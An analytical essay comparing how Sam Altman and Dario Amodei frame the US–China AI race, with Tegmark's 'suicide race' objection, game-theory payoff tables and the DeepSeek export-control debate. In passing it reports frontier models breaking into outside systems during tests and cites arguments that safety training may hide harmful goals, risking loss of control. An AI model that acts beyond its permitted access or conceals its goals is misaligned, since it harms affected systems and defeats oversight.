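# How Sam Altman and Dario Amodei frame the US–China AI race as democracy against authoritarianism

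## Sam Altman's 2024 argument for a US-led coalition

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which he co-founded in 2021 after working at OpenAI. They are commercial rivals and disagree about many things, but since 2024 both have argued that a US-led group of democracies should stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, also wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that "democracies should lead in AI development". Their post was about Google's revised principles, which, Fortune (2025) noted, no longer included its vow not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

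The argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after of these. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights, including someone who stole them, can run the model without paying to train it. A company that publishes the weights (an "open-weight" release) cannot take the model back.

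Chips are physical goods, so governments can stop them at the border. US and allied export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), the US government has spent years trying to restrict China's supply of Nvidia chips, saying it worries they would strengthen the Chinese armed forces.

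The United States and China are the main contenders because their companies build the strongest models. The United States has the chip designers and the leading labs. China's government plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese labs are close behind the American ones. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026.

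### The op-ed

Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024, three months before Amodei set out his own version, the "entente strategy". Altman described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI, spread its benefits and open up access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments or movements use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024). Altman thought America's lead was fragile because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up. He cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world".

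Altman thinks it matters who leads in AI because of how he expects authoritarian leaders to behave. In a passage reported by Axios (2024), he wrote that they would "keep a close hold" on AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to cement their own power. If they took the lead, he predicted, they would also force companies, including American ones, to share user data, and would find new ways to spy on their own citizens or build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

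To keep the lead on the democratic side, he asked for four things:

1. Security. Companies and the government should quickly develop defences that stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data.
2. Infrastructure and skills. The country needs far more data centres and power plants, and people with the training to work in AI. Altman's precedent is the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable, which in his account kept America at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
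3. Commercial diplomacy. Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules while other countries build AI systems, including which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
4. Global norms. Countries need some way to agree on how to develop and deploy AI. Altman named two possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices civilian nuclear energy, and ICANN, the body that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate internet names and addresses.

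In discussing norms, Altman also wrote that the United States would have to engage with China and keep up a dialogue. Neither Axios nor Ma mentions this point, which changes the tone of the piece. Altman had already sought China's cooperation a year earlier, when The Star ran the headline *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023).

### Three meanings of "democratic AI"

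Altman's argument depends heavily on the word "democratic", which he used loosely. It could describe AI that companies in democracies make, AI that is open to many people, or AI that voters govern. An American lead secures AI made in democracies more or less by definition, but it doesn't automatically secure wide access or public control. The four proposals differ in how much of either they require.

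The security proposal requires only that the AI be made in a democracy. It would keep the weights under American control, which if anything would make wide access harder, since publishing a model's weights is the most thorough way to open it up.

More data centres improve access by adding capacity to serve users, but companies still decide what those users pay and whether they can get the best models at all. On access, the record favours Altman. ChatGPT has passed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), and it grew that large because OpenAI wanted customers.

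Commercial diplomacy also depends on access, but only for countries the US government trusts. It aims to bring American AI to those countries and keep the chips from others.

The remaining proposal, global norms, is the only one that requires voters to govern AI in some sense, and a technological lead helps it least. A lead gives the US government bargaining power over international standards, but it does not make Congress pass a law or give a voter in Ohio or Kenya any say over what OpenAI trains next. ICANN is an odd model for this because it is a nonprofit corporation that answers to no electorate. Truthdig's opinion essay *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the bluntest version of the complaint, that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Requiring public consent for every new product seems too demanding, since nobody voted on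 the smartphone, but the complaint has more force against companies whose own leaders warn that their product could be catastrophic.

Altman's prediction that authoritarian states would hoard AI's benefits has not held up well so far. Anyone can download, modify and run Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If "democratic" means open to many people, Kimi K3 is more democratic than the closed models OpenAI sells. Altman could answer that he was warning about a China in the lead, and that a government has reasons to let its companies give models away while they are catching up, but would lose those reasons once they were ahead. That is a fair reply, since China has not had such a lead, but it also means that the op-ed's central prediction is untested, and the nearest available evidence is against it.

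### "No third option" and the dialogue with China

Altman's claim that there is no third option doesn't rule out a dialogue with Beijing if the two options are about who leads. A country can try to stay ahead of a rival while negotiating with it. The IAEA is a decent example, since governments set it up in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals.

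Altman's claim that there are only two options is wrong if the options are the kinds of world that could result. Norms agreed between Washington and Beijing would produce a third, neither purely democratic nor purely authoritarian. Altman's own model, the IAEA, supports this possibility because China is a member. He probably meant that the options are about who leads. That claim is more modest than his rhetoric suggests, because it leaves open how large the lead should be and what America should concede in the talks.

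Even then, Altman's two futures leave out other possible outcomes. It may be that neither side holds a clear lead. AI systems could also act against human wishes without people being able to stop them, and having a democracy in charge of the data centre would not help much with that. Axios reported that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

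In April 2026, Altman presented a choice quite different from the one in The Washington Post. He wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that power in the future can either be held by "a small handful of companies" that control superintelligence or be decentralised among people. He does not mention China there. It is hard to hold both views and still insist that there are only two options.

### The first replies

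The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, responded the day the op-ed appeared. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls, but called the safety component "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never ships. Green-Lowe said in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) that Altman was "not calling for any immediate regulation", only for investments that would benefit his business and for a vague international body in the distant future.

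In Altman's defence, he had asked Congress in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. But what he and OpenAI said between then and 2026 mostly supports Green-Lowe. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary scheme and for protection from state AI laws. Two months later Altman urged senators not to let ill-considered rules slow America down, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. By May 2026, almost two years after the op-ed, OpenAI again wanted mandatory measures and asked Washington to require that government researchers evaluate cutting-edge models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting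 and evaluation before release, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The other early reply, GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, treated the op-ed as lobbying. In it, Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", an industry so important to American power that the government ought to subsidise it. GZERO also read the op-ed as implying that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. It cited the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who noted that Altman left out the climate impact of AI's electricity use, and that he worried about hackers stealing OpenAI's training data but not about OpenAI taking that data from the people who created it.

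Bade is surely right about the motive, but the claim could still be true. If compute decides who leads, America needs the data centres no matter who profits from them. GZERO's charge of self-regulation is partly unfair, since export controls and investment rules are government regulation. But those rules restrict OpenAI's suppliers, partners and foreign rivals far more than they restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its models, so the charge has some merit there.

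Later events have supported Mitchell's objection more than the others. In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to let American companies keep training on copyrighted work.

### What OpenAI did with the phrase

Those proposals, which Lehane (2025) signed as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, also contain the company's fullest definition of democratic AI. It rests on a free market, on the freedom of developers and users to direct AI tools within common-sense safety standards, and on preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. The definition doesn't cover elections or who decides what an AI company may build, so "liberal AI" would be a more accurate name.

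Lehane's export plan makes the consequences clearer. It modifies the "AI diffusion" rule, which the Biden administration had introduced that January to stop China from obtaining American equipment through third countries. The rule sorted countries into tiers, and those in the top tier could import American AI chips without a cap, as Fortune (2025) explained. Lehane proposed the following:

- Tier I would take in countries that commit to deploying AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens" and pose little risk of passing chips on.
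- Tier II would shrink to countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology leak to China and its partners.
- Tier III, China and a small group of aligned countries, could not have "democratic AI systems" at all.

A government can make the Tier I pledge without holding elections. Tier III would deny the technology to everyone in China, although Altman had objected that authoritarian rulers would keep its benefits from people. Lehane reasoned partly in sales terms, describing the "total addressable market" as the entire world except China and its few allies.

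In May 2025, OpenAI turned the plan into a commercial programme called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries and to provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's infrastructure project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI added that close partnership with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. Hendrix (2025) questioned this at a time when he saw democracy faltering in the United States itself. The choice of partners raises a similar doubt. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI has explored projects in Norway, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy.

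In 2026 the emphasis moved to the least-noticed part of the op-ed. Lehane told reporters in May that OpenAI would support a US-led global governance body modelled on the IAEA, with China as a member, according to Claims Journal. On July 1 Altman proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times. It would set standards, assess risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. In 2024 the condition for joining had been shared values. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) observes that enforcement is the weak point, because inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. By August Altman also wanted government, rather than any one company, to hold the tools for slowing AI development, which is the closest he has come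 to proposing that voters govern AI.

### Did Altman change his mind about export controls?

Altman supported chip export controls less strongly than his company did. In the op-ed he asked for "clarity" about how Washington would implement them. GZERO read this as a call for additional controls, but he does not ask for more in the passage that Axios quotes. In August 2025 a reporter asked him whether it would be reassuring if fewer advanced chips reached China. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he replied, according to Asianet Newsable, citing CNBC. He said the government might control the wrong thing, or people might build their own chip factories or find workarounds. In October 2026, Huxiu reports, he said that he wanted America to lead, but that weights can travel over a network and blocking hardware will not settle the long-term rivalry. He has therefore sounded doubtful for over a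 year, and the op-ed does not show that he was ever enthusiastic. Amodei argues the opposite in his essay on DeepSeek.

OpenAI's official position has changed more. In March 2025 it supported "strict export controls" on China. Its proposed federal framework of June 2026 had a single line about strengthening export controls and did not name China. By October, congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that the company had stopped pushing for limits, as summarised in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). One lobbyist attributed the silence to a reluctance to challenge President Trump, who is close to Nvidia. OpenAI also had its own ties to Nvidia, which completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026 and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre.

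Then allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia alarmed Washington. By mid-November the Speaker of the House was describing a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, Reuters reported, and lawmakers were pressing at least four bills. Within days OpenAI was backing the push in Congress, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). The evidence about motive is thin and comes largely from anonymous aides and lobbyists. Still, the timing is easier to explain if OpenAI was adjusting its position to the politics than if it had twice changed its mind about whether the controls work.

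## Dario Amodei's entente strategy and Max Tegmark's objection

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a mostly hopeful essay about what "powerful AI", which he likens to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could do for the world. He is much less hopeful about peace and governance. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to advance democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict. If anything he thinks it suits autocrats, who rely on propaganda and surveillance. He recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China, and that people once thought the internet would favour democracy. He concludes that anyone who wants AI to favour democracy will "have to fight for that outcome", and that success is perhaps not even likely.

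### How the entente would work

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use its lead to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than facing a stronger opponent.

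Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. That precedent is only partly reassuring. Atoms for Peace led to the IAEA, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to supply for peaceful purposes. A coalition could keep more control over AI if it ran the models in its own data centres, because it could then cut off a country that broke the bargain, which it could not do with open-weight models.

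In the best case, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He thinks AI might then favour democracy after all. Democratic governments could counter propaganda and offer information and AI services that autocracies could not block. Dissidents could carry an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

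The offer to Beijing is the weakest part of Amodei's plan. He wants China to stop competing in return for AI's benefits, while the coalition gives Chinese citizens tools for undermining repressive governments. The Chinese Communist Party does not want to lose power as the Soviet party did in 1991, so a leadership that took this threat seriously would have good reason to refuse and to build its own AI as fast as it could. The offer should work better on smaller autocracies, which have no realistic chance of building frontier models themselves.

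In a footnote, Amodei attributes the name "entente" to the title of a "forthcoming" paper from RAND, an American research organisation, that laid out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, although it may have kept the work private or renamed it. The public case for the entente is therefore a few paragraphs of Amodei's essay, without the detailed analysis expected from the RAND paper.

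### The coalition in 2026

Amodei supplied more of the detail himself in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He no longer used the word "entente", and the coalition had become something closer to a treaty organisation. Its members would:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks;
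- spread the benefits, for example by harmonising how they approve new drugs;
- defend each other with AI-driven cyberdefence, drones and intelligence;
- help each other through any crisis of employment that AI causes.

Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants for the United States. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Membership would start with democracies and widen to less natural allies that meet the standards. Amodei writes that ideally the whole world would join.

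Amodei explains why a lead matters so much by imagining a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. It could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, and still have half left. He suggests that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

But three years is longer than any lead his own company expects. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, put the American lead at "at least several months" and said 12 to 24 months was possible if Washington closed the gaps in its controls. China also has nuclear weapons, unlike the swordsmen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that one country might need a very large lead to dominate another, and that the country behind can narrow the lead by stealing model weights, training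 its own models on the leader's outputs (distillation), or sabotaging data centres. Amodei could reply that a year's lead will matter more once AI does most AI research. That seems right, but faster research would also make the leader's own AI harder to control.

Two changes from 2024 make the plan more defensible. Countries now have to meet standards of conduct rather than support a strategy to promote democracy, so a monarchy that gave up AI surveillance could in principle qualify. The new version also drops "scaling quickly", which Amodei's best-known critic had objected to, from the coalition's goals and includes common safety rules. By September, Amodei was asking for slower growth in AI capabilities.

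### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also runs an AI safety research group there, replied to Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. AGI in this sense is close enough to Amodei's "powerful AI" for this argument.

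Tegmark argues that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. As evidence, he argued in 2024 that forecasts of AGI had moved much closer while research on control had not kept up. He said much of that research trained models not to *say* harmful things, which might hide harmful goals without removing them, and that researchers could not properly define or measure a model's goals. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

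The argument is strong because it works even for someone who fully shares Amodei's fear of autocracy. An AI beyond human control would remove both the Chinese Communist Party and the US government from power, whichever of them had funded it. Tegmark also notes that Amodei agrees AI could take over, and differs only in predicting that he won't lose control of it. Tegmark foresees an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother instead of Amodei's "eternal 1991".

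Tegmark's objection depends on control failing almost every time. If whoever built AGI first had an 80% chance of keeping control of it, the race would still be a terrible gamble, but it would matter who won. Several readers made versions of this point in comments on Tegmark's essay and linked to plans for aligning AGI. He replied to one of them that the plan contained no proofs or quantitative limits on the risk. That is a good reason not to rely on such a plan when building AGI, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

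The evidence since then doesn't settle the matter. AI models have broken into outside systems during tests, and Amodei himself wrote in June 2026 that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind", but people have kept the ability to shut these systems down. Tegmark has the stronger argument about how little anyone can guarantee. However, he has not shown that disaster is close to certain, as it would have to be for "suicide" to be accurate.

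### Tool AI

Tegmark proposes instead to develop "tool AI" at full speed and hold back AGI until someone can show that it is safe. He defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the scientific AI behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. Governments would set safety standards, as they do for drugs and aircraft, with few requirements for low-risk tools and strict ones for dangerous tools. Companies would have to prove that their systems meet these standards.

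For AGI, the proof would have to be quantitative. Tegmark cites jet engines, whose risk of failure must stay below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must stay below 0.0001% per year. Because an uncontrollable AGI could cause harm before its release, the rules would also cover development. The United States and China would each adopt such standards for their own sake, and would then have reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

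The phrase "AI that we can control" presupposes that we can tell which systems are controllable, which is the hardest question. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins clearly qualifies. A general assistant that writes code and runs other programs may not, and nobody can calculate its failure rate as engineers can for a turbine. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked in 2024 where OpenAI's o1-preview would fit, and the question is harder for the far more capable agents of 2026. Another reader pointed out that people could use a controllable AI to help build an uncontrollable one. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. If a regulator applied such standards strictly, OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore have to withdraw much of what they now sell.

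Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position. In June 2026 he also took aviation as his model, proposing that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. Their remaining difference is over what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Under Amodei's scheme, the government could block a model only if it found an unacceptable risk, whereas Tegmark would keep AGI off the market until its maker had proved it safe.

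### Would each side hold back?

Whether tool AI could work between rivals depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this out in a series of payoff tables. The table below gives one side's payoffs. Only the ranking of the numbers matters. The last row, added here, illustrates Tegmark's view.

| View of the race | Neither side races | Only this side races | Only the rival races | Both race |
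|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A suicide race (illustration) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because haste makes catastrophes likelier, and lower the value of winning alone because a lead may not bring domination. Racing is then better only if the rival races too, so a government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, whereas in a true suicide race holding back is always better.

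This explains why Tegmark told readers that the two powers would not need a treaty to hold back. Neither Washington nor the Communist Party wants to hand its power to a machine. But he also claims that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. If self-interest is enough to keep Beijing out, an American race should not draw it in. He reconciles the two claims by saying that neither leadership yet understands the payoffs. His prediction of mutual restraint therefore depends on persuading both governments of the danger, and a government that is only half persuaded may prefer the risk of losing control to the risk of losing to its rival.

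*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more mathematical model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Only racing is stable when this risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. But in their model a rival's lead only reduces profits and never lets the rival take over permanently, which is the outcome Amodei fears most. The model therefore probably makes restraint look easier than it would be between governments.

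### Is China racing to AGI?

According to much of the published research, China is not racing to build AGI, or at least not yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, found in 2025 that neither Chinese public statements nor the visible pattern of investment showed China doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter argument that the story of a US–China race began as a fiction, that almost only Westerners promote it, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

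Anthropic takes the opposite view. It describes Chinese labs as "chasing the frontier" and the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It cites tens of billions of dollars in state support for AI and chips, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in this conclusion, which makes its admissions more telling. It acknowledges that Beijing's "AI+" policy gives high priority to spreading AI through the economy and the state. It also cautions that the word "race", which it uses itself, can falsely imply a finish line.

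In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed three signs that no real race to AGI was under way: governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. These signs have since become less clear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, but Kimi K3 came out as an open-weight model that summer.

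China is most likely a fast follower. Its companies stay as close to the American frontier as their chips allow, while its government cares most about putting AI to use. But Beijing protects its freedom to go further. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), it endorses general principles of responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain China's AI progress. Public evidence also cannot rule out a secret programme.

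The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and more than a year later Beijing still did not seem to have answered with an all-out race. This counts against Tegmark's "virtually guarantees". It also counts against Amodei's urgency, but less, because a follower a few months behind would still reach powerful AI soon after the leader.

Anthropic accepts that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It proposes a longer lead over China, which would give American companies time to be careful. But OpenAI would still be racing Anthropic and Google even if every Chinese lab were two years behind. A lead over China would create time for safety only if something also stopped the American companies from using that time to compete with each other.

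### Comparing the two risks

The disagreement comes down to a comparison. Racing is worth it only if

(fall in the probability of lasting autocratic dominance × its harm) > (rise in the probability of loss of control × its harm).

The numbers below are invented for illustration, and neither man has endorsed them. Lasting autocratic dominance counts as a harm of 50, and losing control of AI counts as a harm of 100.

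| Illustration | Chance of autocratic dominance if the US races | Chance of loss of control if the US races | Benefit of racing | Cost of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to Amodei in 2024 | Falls from 30% to 10% | Rises from 5% to 8% | 0.20 × 50 = 10 | 0.03 × 100 = 3 |
| Closer to Tegmark | Falls from 10% to 5% | Rises from 20% to 50% | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 0.30 × 100 = 30 |

The United States should race under the first set of numbers but not under the second. Both rows use the same harms, so Amodei and Tegmark could agree on how bad each outcome would be and still disagree about racing. They disagree about how likely people are to keep control of AI that they build in a hurry. With Tegmark's probabilities, racing would make sense only if autocratic dominance were more than six times as bad as losing control.

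The two probabilities also affect each other. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* observed that an autocrat can dominate the world through AI only if somebody still controls the AI. The more likely loss of control is, the less there is to gain by beating the autocrat. China's behaviour affects both sides of the inequality. An American race gives less protection against autocracy than Amodei hopes if it provokes a Chinese one, and American restraint removes less of the danger than Tegmark hopes if China would build AGI anyway.

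Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a US–China contest over AGI, divided in much the same way. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an "entente", a word they used for nearly the opposite of Amodei's plan.

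The inequality also shows that Amodei's 2024 strategy combined two policies that a government can separate, scaling quickly and keeping chips from China. Scaling quickly raises the risk of losing control, but chip controls need not, and they might even lower it by reducing competitive pressure from China. Even on Tegmark's numbers, a 5-percentage-point fall in the chance of autocratic dominance would justify chip controls, provided that they slow China down and do not provoke it into the race he fears.

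## Amodei's essay on DeepSeek and the case for chip export controls

Chip controls became harder to defend in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's model of the same kind. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model released the previous month that the company said cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up even though Washington had kept the best chips from China.

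Amodei replied on January 29 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made chip export controls "even more existentially important". He thought DeepSeek's low costs were normal for the industry, and that cheaper training would make chips more valuable.

### Why DeepSeek's costs did not surprise Amodei

Amodei starts from three "dynamics" of AI development:

1. Scaling laws. Spending more on training gives steadily better results. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
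2. Falling costs. Labs keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. A twofold improvement would let a lab reach 40% for $5 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone gave a 1.68-fold improvement a year. By 2025 he guessed that the overall rate was about fourfold.
3. New training methods. From 2020 to 2023 labs mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In 2024 they began to scale a second stage, reinforcement learning, which improves reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Labs were spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains.

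New training methods made R1 possible. For a while, any lab with a strong pretrained model could cheaply add reasoning in a second stage of training, but Amodei expected this to end as labs spent more on that stage.

Falling training costs explain the low price of V3, which Amodei considered DeepSeek's real innovation. He judged V3 about two times worse on the scaling curve than the best American models of a year earlier. With costs falling fourfold a year, V3 would normally cost 4 × 2 = 8 times less to train than those models. Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, the trend predicts about $4 million for V3, and DeepSeek spent slightly more than that. If it means $50 million, V3's cost was almost exactly on trend. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to matching American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less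 money.

The conclusion depends on the fourfold annual rate, which is a guess. At the 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, the trend would predict a cost of about $9 million for V3 if Sonnet cost $30 million, and DeepSeek's cost would have been well below that. But the 2020 estimate left out better hardware, and Amodei had some evidence for a faster rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks and cost users about a tenth as much.

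The $6 million also paid for only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American labs had two or three times as many.

Amodei argues that cheaper training won't reduce demand for chips. If a company with $100 million finds a way to halve training costs, it could rebuild its old model for $50 million, but he expects it to spend the full $100 million on a model that would previously have cost $200 million, because a smarter model is worth so much more. Investors who sold Nvidia shares seem to have assumed the opposite. Amodei has been right so far. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

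### Two worlds

Amodei forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. He thought several American companies would "definitely" have enough chips, but China would have enough only if export controls failed.

Amodei argues that if China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides, but he doubts that it would stay balanced. China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which is also the hope behind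 the entente strategy.

Amodei does not adequately support his argument that parity could lead to Chinese dominance. China's manufacturing is an advantage if wars depend on drones, but the United States spends far more on its armed forces. Beijing would also see a lasting American lead much as Amodei sees a lasting Chinese one. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* put this harshly, as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese.

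In a footnote, Amodei says he wants to prevent China from gaining military dominance, but that it should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. Chip controls cannot block one use and allow the other, because a hospital and an army can use the same chips. China would have to get those benefits as medicines or services produced by foreign AI.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised the two worlds in a pair of scenarios for 2028. In the first, tighter controls have secured the 12-to-24-month lead, and China does not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government has done little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap AI to poorer countries.

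In his 2025 essay, Amodei feared that China would have millions of advanced chips. Anthropic's worry in the 2026 text is that China will stay close to the United States in AI even though it makes few such chips itself. This newer view is more realistic, but by adopting it Anthropic concedes that chips are less decisive than Amodei first claimed. The company now asks for action against distillation and help exporting American AI, as well as tighter chip controls.

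### Does scarcity help Chinese engineers?

On the day Amodei published his essay, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the opposite case. It argued that engineers who cannot get more chips must use theirs efficiently, while American engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to do so. Once China learns to make leading chips, which Brookings considers inevitable, it will have both the chips and the more efficient methods. Brookings added that companies could already buy controlled chips on a black market or use chips in other countries remotely. It recommended that the United States try to outrun China by investing at home.

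Amodei replies that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American labs, so scarcity cannot explain its success. This is only partly convincing, because DeepSeek's main advances were in using memory and compute more efficiently, which is what a company with fewer and weaker chips would work on. But DeepSeek had bought many of its chips legally, which weakens the claim that it proved the controls useless. The H800, a Hopper chip, was legal to export until October 2023, and the weaker H20 was still legal to export when Amodei wrote.

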